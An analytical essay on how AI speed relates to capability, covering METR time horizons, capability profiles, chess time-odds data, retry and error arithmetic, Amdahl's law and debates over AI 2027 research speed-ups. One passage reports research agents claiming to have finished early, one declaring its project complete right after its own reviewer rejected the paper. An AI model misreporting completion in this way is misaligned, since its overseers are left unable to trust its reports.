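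METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the results that cites The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and says that horizons double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and approximate at best.

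Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A 50% chance of success is also too low for a lot of work. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says it can't report a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR also considers it fraught to speculate about horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most jobs that take people months involve working with others.

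In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a very small and biased sample of people. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring and few penalties for mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. It also says that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply.

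These objections weaken the horizon as a forecast of what AI can do at work. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, as METR's method predicts, but they also failed many that people found easy. Speed-up may follow a similar pattern to success. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has seen agents finish simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow.

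### Measured capability profiles

A time horizon combines a system's abilities into one number. Scoring each ability separately in a profile makes it easier to see which tasks will have no speed-up. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, speed is one of ten abilities and contributed nothing to GPT-5's gain over GPT-4. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems contributed seven points, and mathematics and hearing contributed six each.

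Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, built profiles in a different way. They listed 18 capabilities, such as working memory and theory of mind (working out what other people think). Two AI models then rated how much of each capability some 19,500 benchmark questions demanded, on a scale from 0 to 5. The team dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed too much. It merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, because many of them tended to occur together in the same questions:

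- language
- semantic memory (general knowledge)
- episodic memory (memory of events)
- information integration and control
- action planning and simulation
- instrumental reasoning
- social cognition
- object permanence

None of the eight is speed.

The next step was to infer each system's level on every dimension from the questions it got right and wrong. For each dimension that a question involves, the model subtracts the question's demand from the system's level to get a margin. It then combines the margins into a chance of success. Suppose a system has a margin of +2 on language and −1 on object permanence, with no other adjustment. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the model averages the margins to 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success. If the weakest ability is the bottleneck, only the −1 counts and the chance is 27%. A single setting moves the model between these two cases.

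Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on eight dimensions and found that scores varied more between dimensions than between model families. Switching to another company's model may therefore do little to fix a weakness that most models share. The team also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work which capabilities their jobs needed most, and the answers overlapped heavily. A system that is weak in one of these common capabilities would struggle in many jobs, however fast it ran. The profiles are less informative about very demanding work, because no test question reached the top level of demand on any dimension and few reached the level below.

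### What response time reveals

In people, speed and ability are harder to separate. Psychologists who design tests sometimes record how long a person takes on each question, because the time reflects effort, fluency and deliberation. In a common model, the logarithm of the response time equals a term for how long the question usually takes, minus a term for the person's speed, plus noise. The model allows speed and ability to be correlated.

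Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that this doesn't carry over to most AI systems. A model's response time depends heavily on the chip, the network and how many other requests the model is handling, which have little to do with ability. For example, OpenAI's standard and Ultrafast services for GPT-5.6 Sol run the same model at very different speeds.

Time may become informative again when a system can decide how much to think. For such systems, Jo and Wilson propose a model with one term for how much a system tends to deliberate and another for the hardware and its load. The deliberation term has the opposite sign to the human speed term, because a system that deliberates more takes longer. Researchers could use the model to find systems that think longer than a task requires, but they would have to measure ability separately.

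Aggarwal and colleagues made a simple correction of this kind. They kept each agent's recorded actions and waits but assumed that every model wrote 100 tokens a second. In the original OSWorld measurements, Claude Opus 5 took 86 seconds and GPT-6 Astra took 90, both at their low settings. At equal token rates, Astra was faster because it wrote fewer tokens.

The same formula cuts Astra's time from 90 seconds to about 30, which would raise its speed-up over the human median from 1.25 to nearly 4 without changing its answers. This estimate is optimistic because the formula leaves out the pause before each reply begins.

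## When more thinking time makes up for lower ability

A system's chance of solving a problem usually depends on how long it can work. A success curve plots that chance against the time allowed. The curve often rises steeply at first and then flattens, and the level where it flattens is the system's ceiling for that kind of problem.

If p(T) is a system's chance of success within T hours, an otherwise identical system that thinks S times faster has a chance of p(S × T), as long as neither has to wait for anything. The faster system reaches every point on the curve sooner, but the ceiling stays the same. (METR's time horizons come from a different curve, which plots success against the time a task takes people.)

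Suppose a mathematics journal has a stack of proofs that each contain one error. A human expert is slow but would eventually find 90% of the errors. An AI system is faster but would never find more than 40%, because the rest are too hard for it to find. The table assumes that in time T the expert finds a share 0.9 × (1 − e^(−T/20)) of the errors and the system finds 0.4 × (1 − e^(−T/2)).

| Time allowed per proof | Expert | AI system | Same system, ten times faster |
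|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | 9% | 37% |
| 2 hours | 9% | 25% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 32 hours | 72% | 40% | 40% |

The tenfold speed-up helps a lot if the journal needs an answer in half an hour. But the expert overtakes the original system after about 11.7 hours, and the speed-up delays this by less than three minutes, because by then the original system has found nearly every error it can.

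### Agents and experts with the same hours

Some tests compare the scores of AI agents and people given the same amount of time. In RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research-engineering tasks, AI agents scored higher when both had two hours, and human experts scored higher when both had a total of 32 hours.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, found a similar crossover on longer work. They asked agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch and marked each attempt against a detailed scheme. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored higher than people with doctoral training in the early hours, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people were slow to start, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work,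 and o1 reached 26.6%. (The participants were free to use AI assistants, so this isn't a pure measure of human ability.)

Part of the problem was that most of the models often stopped well before their 12-hour limit, either because they claimed to have finished or because they had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues removed the option of stopping early and told the agents to work in small steps. This raised o1's average score on the full set of 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Tripling o1's limit to 36 hours added only another 1.6 points.

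Much stronger agents still made poor use of long runs in 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. The study itself, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reports that both runs ended with more than half of the budget for running the model unspent. One agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within the first 14 hours. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

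The study suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people. An agent could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it doesn't seem to plan as if it can. If this is right, some of the plateau comes from habit, and better training could remove it.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared running time with quality for 135 submissions by nine agents on open research problems and found no evidence that longer runs gave better work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, and was among the weakest agents on one of the two marking schemes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest median run, at 2.9 hours, and did best on both schemes. Among runs by the same agent, time and quality were also almost unrelated.

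This is weaker evidence than the o1 result, because nobody controlled how long the agents ran. An agent may run longer on a problem because it is stuck, which would hide any benefit from the extra hours. Starace and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the same run at several points.

### What a chess engine gains from time

Chess provides better measurements, because an engine can play thousands of games at any time limit. An engine searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to search, so doubling the time lets the engine look only a little further.

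Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%, counting draws as half. In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* measured how many points each of 11 engines gained each time its thinking time doubled. The table shows four of the engines.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
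|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | +52 | +43 | +35 | +24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |

The strongest engines gained least from extra time, and most engines gained less with each doubling. Draws also became more common as thinking time increased. Each engine played against a copy of itself, so the figures may not hold exactly against other opponents.

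Extra time can make up for a modest difference in ability. Stockfish 11 was about 200 points weaker than Stockfish 14. It gained 169 points from doubling its time per move twice and 243 from doubling it three times, so it would have needed between four and eight times as long to catch up. Fruit was 1,000 points weaker than Stockfish 14. It gained about 118 points per doubling, so it would have needed roughly 360 times as long, and more if its gains shrank as the other engines' gains did.

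A more recent chess engine's rating rose faster at first as search increased. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a neural network that chose moves without any search was rated 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card, it reached 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling.

The same project trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, still 241 points below the large one with 10,000, so ten times as much search didn't make up for the weaker network. At its latest rate of improvement, 176 points per tenfold increase in searches, the small network would need more than 200 times as many searches to match the large one. Each search would take less computation, but the small network would have to be very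 much faster to make up the difference.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes many AI programs as "anytime algorithms", which give better results the more computing they get. On simple, well-defined problems, usually search or planning, some would reach the best possible answer with unlimited computing. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, their results level off below that.

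### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models that reason before they answer can gain a lot from extra time, but with diminishing returns. In the Artificial Analysis measurements from October 2026, moving Claude Opus 5.5 from its low reasoning setting to its maximum raised its score by 23 points and made the wait for an answer about 137 times longer. Moving GPT-6 Astra from medium to maximum raised its score by six points and made the wait about 62 times longer.

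Opus gains about three points per doubling of the wait, and Astra gains about one. The settings aren't comparable between companies, and the wait is only a rough guide to how much a model reasons. Still, a 23-point difference is larger than the gap between many models, so the same system can look strong or weak depending on how long its user will wait. Faster hardware would make the maximum setting practical for more purposes, but it wouldn't change the model's score.

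### When trying again works

A fast system can also use its time to make many separate attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. With p at 5% and 60 attempts, this comes to about 95%. A system that thinks 60 times faster than a person could make all 60 attempts while the person made one, provided that each attempt took as many steps as the person's.

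| Chance per attempt | Chance after 60 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The number of attempts needed is roughly three divided by p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If ability is measured by p, a system with a hundredth of the ability needs about a hundred times the speed. If p is zero, more speed doesn't help.

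The formula also applies only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Trying a password shows whether it works, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Most of the RE-Bench tasks came with a scoring function that an agent could run on its own work. PaperBench agents couldn't see the marking scheme, and Starace and colleagues found that marking one attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours. Marking sixty attempts that way would take more human time than doing the work.

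An unreliable check limits what retries can achieve, and running the system faster produces an accepted answer sooner without making it more likely to be right. Suppose a system tries until the check accepts an answer, and the check accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, then out of 1,000 attempts the check accepts 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 72% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, the check accepts one right answer and about 20 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right less than 5% of the time.

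The other assumption is that attempts are independent, which is often untrue of real agents, as it was of Astra on OSWorld. If an agent always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, its average success rate is 5%, but 60 attempts at each task solve no more tasks than one attempt does.

METR's data suggest that repeated runs of one AI on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In 83% of the sets of runs examined in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), either all runs succeeded or all failed, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Retries help most when a system varies its approach.

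### How errors add up

A long task can fail at any of its steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, it has a 0.97^32, or about 38%, chance of completing a 32-step task correctly. Taking the steps faster doesn't change that chance.

Speed helps if the system can use the time it saves to check its work. If it can recognise a wrong step and retry it once, the chance of failing at a step falls from 3% to 0.09%, and all 32 steps succeed about 97% of the time. The extra work is small, since only about one step in 33 needs repeating.

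If the system can check only the final result, it has to repeat the whole chain after a failure. Seven attempts at a 32-step chain, or 224 steps in total, give it a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. For a chain of 320 steps, the chance of success per attempt falls to about one in 17,000, and the system would need about 51,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system a thousand times faster than a person would take about 51 times as long to make those attempts as the person takes to make one. If the system could check every step and retry it once after an error, it would complete the 320-step chain in a single pass about 75% of the time.

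In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's results. If an agent's risk of failing is the same for each minute a task would take a person, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and METR's 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours would complete 84% of three-hour tasks but only 6% of 48-hour tasks. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it was between a sixth and a quarter.

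Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the early stages of a long task would be likely to finish it. Zhao objects that METR's curve can't show this. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The risk is constant within each task, but the agent fails 25% of one-hour tasks, while its success rate is less than 1% lower on eleven-hour tasks than on ten-hour ones. The risk appears to fall only because nearly all the longer tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

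Zhao used the agreement between repeated runs to distinguish between the two explanations. For the five leading models in METR's first set of results, the data counted against a constant or falling risk. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also points out that a rising risk would look the same as task difficulty that has little to do with how long people take. If difficulty does have little to do with human time, some tasks of a given length are almost hopeless for an agent and others are easy, and a speed-up helps much more on the easy ones.

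### Whether quality is speed in disguise

According to one philosophical argument, a machine that seems to think better than a person is only thinking faster. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation by following simple rules one at a time, like a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Given enough time, the person could therefore produce anything that a cleverer machine could.

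By Erdil's figures, a leading model of 2024 needed at least 10^11 arithmetic operations per token. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need more than 30,000 years to work out one token by hand. A person working a billion times faster would still need about 17 minutes. People also make mistakes in long routine calculations, although careful checking could in principle correct them.

A stronger reply is that somebody has to find the right procedure first. A monkey with a very fast computer may know that it wants bananas, but it doesn't know what program would get them. Vinge's dog has the same problem. A person who follows the rules of a chess program plays excellent chess, but the skill went into writing the program. The argument shows that a person could run a better mind's procedure, but not that the person could have come up with it.

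With unlimited time, the person could try every possible program in order of length. The retry formula still applies, but p is very small. There are about 10^90 programs of 300 bits, which is only about 38 characters of text, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The person would also have to recognise the right program on reaching it. No speed-up that could actually exist would give this search a realistic chance of success.

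A better procedure also differs from a faster clock in that its advantage can grow with the size of the problem. Suppose two clerks look for duplicates in a list of names. One compares every name with every other, which takes about n² steps for n names. The other sorts the list alphabetically first, which takes about n × log₂ n. The second method needs 100 times fewer steps for a thousand names and 50,000 times fewer for a million. A clerk who used the first method but worked 1,000 times faster would keep up on lists of up to about 14,000 names but fall further and further behind on longer ones, and any other fixed speed-up would also fall short once the list was long enough.

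Speed and quality are sometimes interchangeable. A clinical trial with a less efficient design can be as reliable as a better-designed one if it includes more patients. A faster search through possible designs may find one that looks like the work of a cleverer engineer. In these cases, a working procedure already exists, and doing more of the same work improves the result.

### Hutter on fast agents and slow surroundings

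Hutter considered an agent that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. If the agent and its surroundings speed up equally, their interaction stays the same, and nobody could notice the change without an outside clock. The agent's speed therefore matters only relative to that of its surroundings.

Suppose a weather forecaster gets one satellite image an hour. If the forecaster thinks ten times faster but the images still arrive hourly, each image comes with the equivalent of ten hours of thinking time. Hutter expected an agent in this position to make more considered decisions, though he suspected a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. If the forecaster's speed stays the same but the images arrive ten times faster, there are only six minutes for each, so decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned. Hutter noted that, from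 the agent's point of view, this is the same as slowing the agent down.

He also discussed tasks on which ability has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player who follows the perfect strategy can't improve, so two perfect players can differ only in speed. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer in our universe could find it by searching to the end of every game. A chess program can keep getting closer to the limit without ever reaching it.

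Hutter didn't think speed was the same thing as intelligence, noting that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he also asked whether the faster of two programs that give identical answers is more intelligent, and concluded that it isn't easy to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. Success curves make this question easier to handle by separating tasks with a deadline, where the faster program does better, from tasks without one, where the two programs do equally well.

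### Wilks's objection

Bostrom thought that a speed superintelligence could eventually develop the technology for a quality superintelligence. Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, found this conclusion odd in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). He argued that computers had become much faster, but that speed alone had not improved the quality of AI. He credited the improvement to better theories and algorithms, along with larger capacity, which made it practical to run computations that people had thought of long before.

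Wilks's example of misleading speed was Watson, an IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He attributed its success largely to pressing the buzzer faster than people could, because it didn't have to wait for a nerve signal to travel from brain to arm. He thought that its methods for finding answers were shallow and that it didn't understand the texts it searched. The quiz rewarded whoever answered first, so the points Watson won through speed were weak evidence of its ability.

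History since then supports Wilks if "speed" means serial speed, because the best models' token rates have risen far less than their abilities. His distinction between speed and capacity is less convincing if "speed" means total computing power. A training run that takes three months today would take 250 years on hardware with a thousandth of the computing power, so nobody would do it. In that sense, faster hardware led to better AI by letting researchers use methods that had been too slow.

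This history doesn't settle Bostrom's claim either, because it concerns fast minds that do research, not fast chips. Whether such minds could raise the limit on their own abilities depends on whether they have any real chance of finding a better design and could recognise it.

### Rating a system by the length of human work it matches

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The definition sets no time limit for the system.

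| Time for the experts | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | negotiating a deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | founding a company, making new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | nearly everything |

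Ngo compares the ceiling of the AI system's success curve with the height of the experts' curve at time t. For the proofs at the mathematics journal, the system is as good as an expert with just under 12 hours, and so is the version that runs ten times faster. Ngo left out the AI's running time because he expected that the hard part would be doing a task at all, and that a system that could do it would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

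He extended the idea to a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. He thought of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working for a year.

A commenter objected that what people do with the time matters more than how much of it they have. Over a month or two of designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), he had built concepts that let him answer questions about it almost instantly. He thought language models would never do this without new algorithms, although they might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month. He added that if GPT-4 couldn't answer a hard question about string theory in five minutes, it probably couldn't answer it in 1,000 years.

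Ngo replied that designing the lidar is a one-month task and his framework treats it as one. He agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. He also doubted that an AI's summary of a long book would soon match what an expert could write in a month, since a good summary requires the same kind of exploring. He thought staying coherent over long periods is very difficult, even for people. He predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at pursuing a plan over several days, though much slower. The six-day research study, which took place in 2026, fits that prediction.

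METR's data suggest that the steps on such a scale aren't equally hard for AI systems. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and METR's tasks are mainly software, but both measure tasks by how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

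## What a faster thinker still has to wait for

Even an AI system that is good enough to do every part of a project speeds up only the thinking. In the wheat project, the plants took five months to grow no matter how fast the desk work went.

Amdahl's law describes this limit. It is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share.

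### Amdahl's law for a project

Suppose a project takes time T with human staff. The waiting share, w, is the fraction of that time that faster thinking doesn't shorten. The waiting therefore takes wT and the thinking takes (1 − w)T. If a system thinks S times faster, the thinking shrinks to (1 − w)T/S and the waiting stays the same, so the project now takes

wT + (1 − w)T/S

The progress speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one. T cancels, which leaves

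progress speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/S)

With w at 20% and S at 100, the bottom of the fraction is 0.2 + 0.008, or 0.208, so the project goes about 4.8 times as fast. Raising S shrinks only the 0.008, so the speed-up never exceeds 5. With w at 1%, the same system makes the project go about 50 times as fast, and the limit is 100.

| Waiting share | S = 10 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
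| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A project reaches half its maximum speed-up once the thinking takes no longer than the waiting. If w is 20%, this happens when the thinking is four times faster. From then on, shortening the waits helps more than speeding up the thinking. If the project takes 100 days at human speed, it takes 20.8 days at S = 100. Doubling S to 200 would save less than half a day more, while halving the waits would save ten days.

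S in this formula must be the factor by which the thinking part gets shorter. For a real system, that is closer to its task speed-up than to its token rate. For the wheat institute's system, S was 25, not 100. With w at 25%, the formula gives the 3.6 found earlier.

People also think while they wait. If the staff did some of their planning while the wheat grew, faster planning would not shorten those five months, so all five count as waiting.

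### What the waits consist of

Most waits are of four kinds, which often overlap:

- **Experiments.** An online shop that compares two page designs has to wait until enough customers have visited each.
- **Computing time.** A training run or a climate simulation takes as long as its chips need, however fast its designer thinks.
- **Other people's replies.** A reviewer, a supplier or an ethics committee answers at human speed.
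- **Physical processes.** Concrete has to set, and a new data centre needs a building and a power supply. (Laboratory biology has long waits of this kind.)

AI researchers spend little time waiting for physical processes until their company needs more chips, but they spend a lot of time waiting for computations to finish. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of ordering the training data makes a model better at translating contracts. The project takes 50 days: 32 for desk work (planning, programming and analysis), 15 for training runs, and three for professional translators to grade the results. A system that does the desk work 100 times faster still has to wait 18 days for the training and grading, 36% of the original time. It finishes the project in 18.3 days, 2.7 times as fast.

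During the 18 days of waiting, the system could do as much thinking as a person does in almost five years. It might use some of that time to avoid later waits. Suppose programming errors spoiled a third of the training runs, and better planning would have made another third unnecessary. Without those runs, the waiting falls to eight days and the project goes six times faster. The waiting share therefore depends partly on how well the system thinks. But the translators still take three days, so better planning and programming could not make the project more than about 17 times faster.

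### The dispute over "AI 2027"

The best-known argument about waits in AI research concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and other forecasters published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland gave about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast. The forecasters estimated how long each stage would take people without AI help or more computing power, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research.

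*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post from the same month, collects their median estimates. They appear below with the largest waiting share that Amdahl's law allows at each multiplier.

| Milestone reached | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Largest waiting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4% |
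| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | 0.05% |

Dividing each period by the speed-up at its start reduces about 117 years of research to less than two years. These speed-ups measure how much faster research progresses, and they are much lower than the speed-ups on individual tasks. By definition, a superhuman coder finishes programming tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies for each human engineer, but research as a whole goes only five times faster.

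The post's author objected that the later multipliers allow almost no time for slow steps. At 2,000 times the speed, a year of research, including any waiting, would have to fit into less than four and a half hours. Besides running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Some of this work may need experts in medicine or law. The author expected some activities to resist automation and delay the rest, and noted that Amdahl's law often matters even when engineers want only a twofold speed-up.

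The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help run them, in a company where researchers spend half their time running experiments. If the AI does the other half of their work instantly, the company can run twice as many experiments, the most Amdahl's law permits. But if each experiment is also three times as informative, research goes six times faster. Amdahl's law limits how fast the company can repeat the same steps, but a better researcher may need fewer steps.

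The author replied that progress in AI isn't just the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, because many other activities contribute. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill that AI systems would probably acquire long after learning to run them, which matters most for the early multipliers.

A commenter made a broader version of the forecasters' argument. Evolution takes millions of years to improve a bird, but people who wanted to fly used methods that worked within years, and built aircraft far heavier than any bird. A fast AI might likewise avoid research that needs months of computing and learn what it can from very small models. The post's author answered that finding better algorithms this way would be valuable, but wouldn't speed up everything else that goes into a leading model.

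Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote about the "slow corporations" with Lifland, raised a different problem with the objection. By the scenario's definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researchers, including whatever would otherwise be the slowest step. The post's example had 200 activities, and AI gave little help with ten of them. If those ten made up 1% of the work, research could go at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt pointed out that even if an AI is only as good as people at those ten activities, it can still do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000.

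He also asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster. He expected pure mathematics, which hardly needs experiments, to advance more than 1,000 times faster. An argument that AI research can't speed up as much therefore has to rest on something mathematics doesn't need, mainly computing power. Greenblatt himself thought the scenario's multipliers were too high.

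*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* largely concedes this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone. But milestones that cover every activity are harder to reach, and the follow-up suggests they might take longer to arrive. It still questions how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such large speed-ups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, human experts and real-world data.

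The concession applies only to a system with no weak abilities, and real systems are better at some things than others. Until a system can do all of the work, the parts it can't do proceed at human speed and count toward the waiting share.

### "Slow corporations" and fixed computing power

Greenblatt and Lifland asked how much more a company could learn from the same chips if its researchers thought faster. They imagined three companies that use the same total computing power, measured in H100-years. One H100-year is the work one H100 chip does in a year.

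| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | mixed, as at a leading AI company | as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

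AutomatedCorp represents a company with 10 million chips and 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times faster than people. In one calendar year, each researcher gets through 50 years of work. From the researchers' point of view the chips are 50 times slower, so the table gives them 200,000 chips for 50 years. (The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the researchers' speed-up per hour is at most about 17.)

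Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. If losing that much time, staff and talent slows research at least tenfold, a similar gain should speed it up by about as much. They estimated that AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more thinking stops helping.

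One possible explanation is that AI companies have already balanced their spending between staff and chips. If so, they would resemble a farm that grows far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that this made a big difference, because the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without either chips or people becoming an absolute limit.

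A commenter replied that the relevant quantity was the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, not total computing power, because researchers learn most from those experiments. The largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments may hardly have changed. On this view, AutomatedCorp's researchers would soon run out of informative experiments. The commenter doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a model from 2019, because it was too weak for the methods to show any effect.

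Greenblatt suggested that the company could aim for a smaller final model so that it could run many experiments near full size. He estimated that making the final training run about 1,000 times smaller would cancel out a little over four years of improvements in algorithms. A company improving its algorithms 20 times faster could make that up in a few months. The commenter agreed that this could work. Greenblatt also pointed out that leading models still use designs that researchers developed at much smaller scales, though another participant said that many ideas that look promising in small models fail in large ones.

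One commenter also objected that SlowCorp is too strange to compare with anything, since it has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for a normal training run. Companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips, so a firm that suddenly had SlowCorp's ratio would struggle until it found new ones. AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain a matching advantage from the reverse change. This weakens the comparison, because the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on the one for SlowCorp. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world that had always had its constraints, but the commenter found it impossible to guess how fast research would go there.

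If faster thinking were the only change, Amdahl's law would require a waiting share below 5% for a 20-fold speed-up. AutomatedCorp's researchers are also better and more numerous than NormalCorp's, so the true share could be higher if they got more out of each experiment. (Another commenter thought 10 likelier than 20, because so many researchers would be hard to coordinate.)

### What happened to software output

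No company resembles AutomatedCorp yet, but many programmers now work with AI agents. Their output shows what happens when one stage of a project gets much faster than the others.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that put no limit on its staff's use of AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

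Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed over that period, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which averaged over the whole period since adoption, found increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

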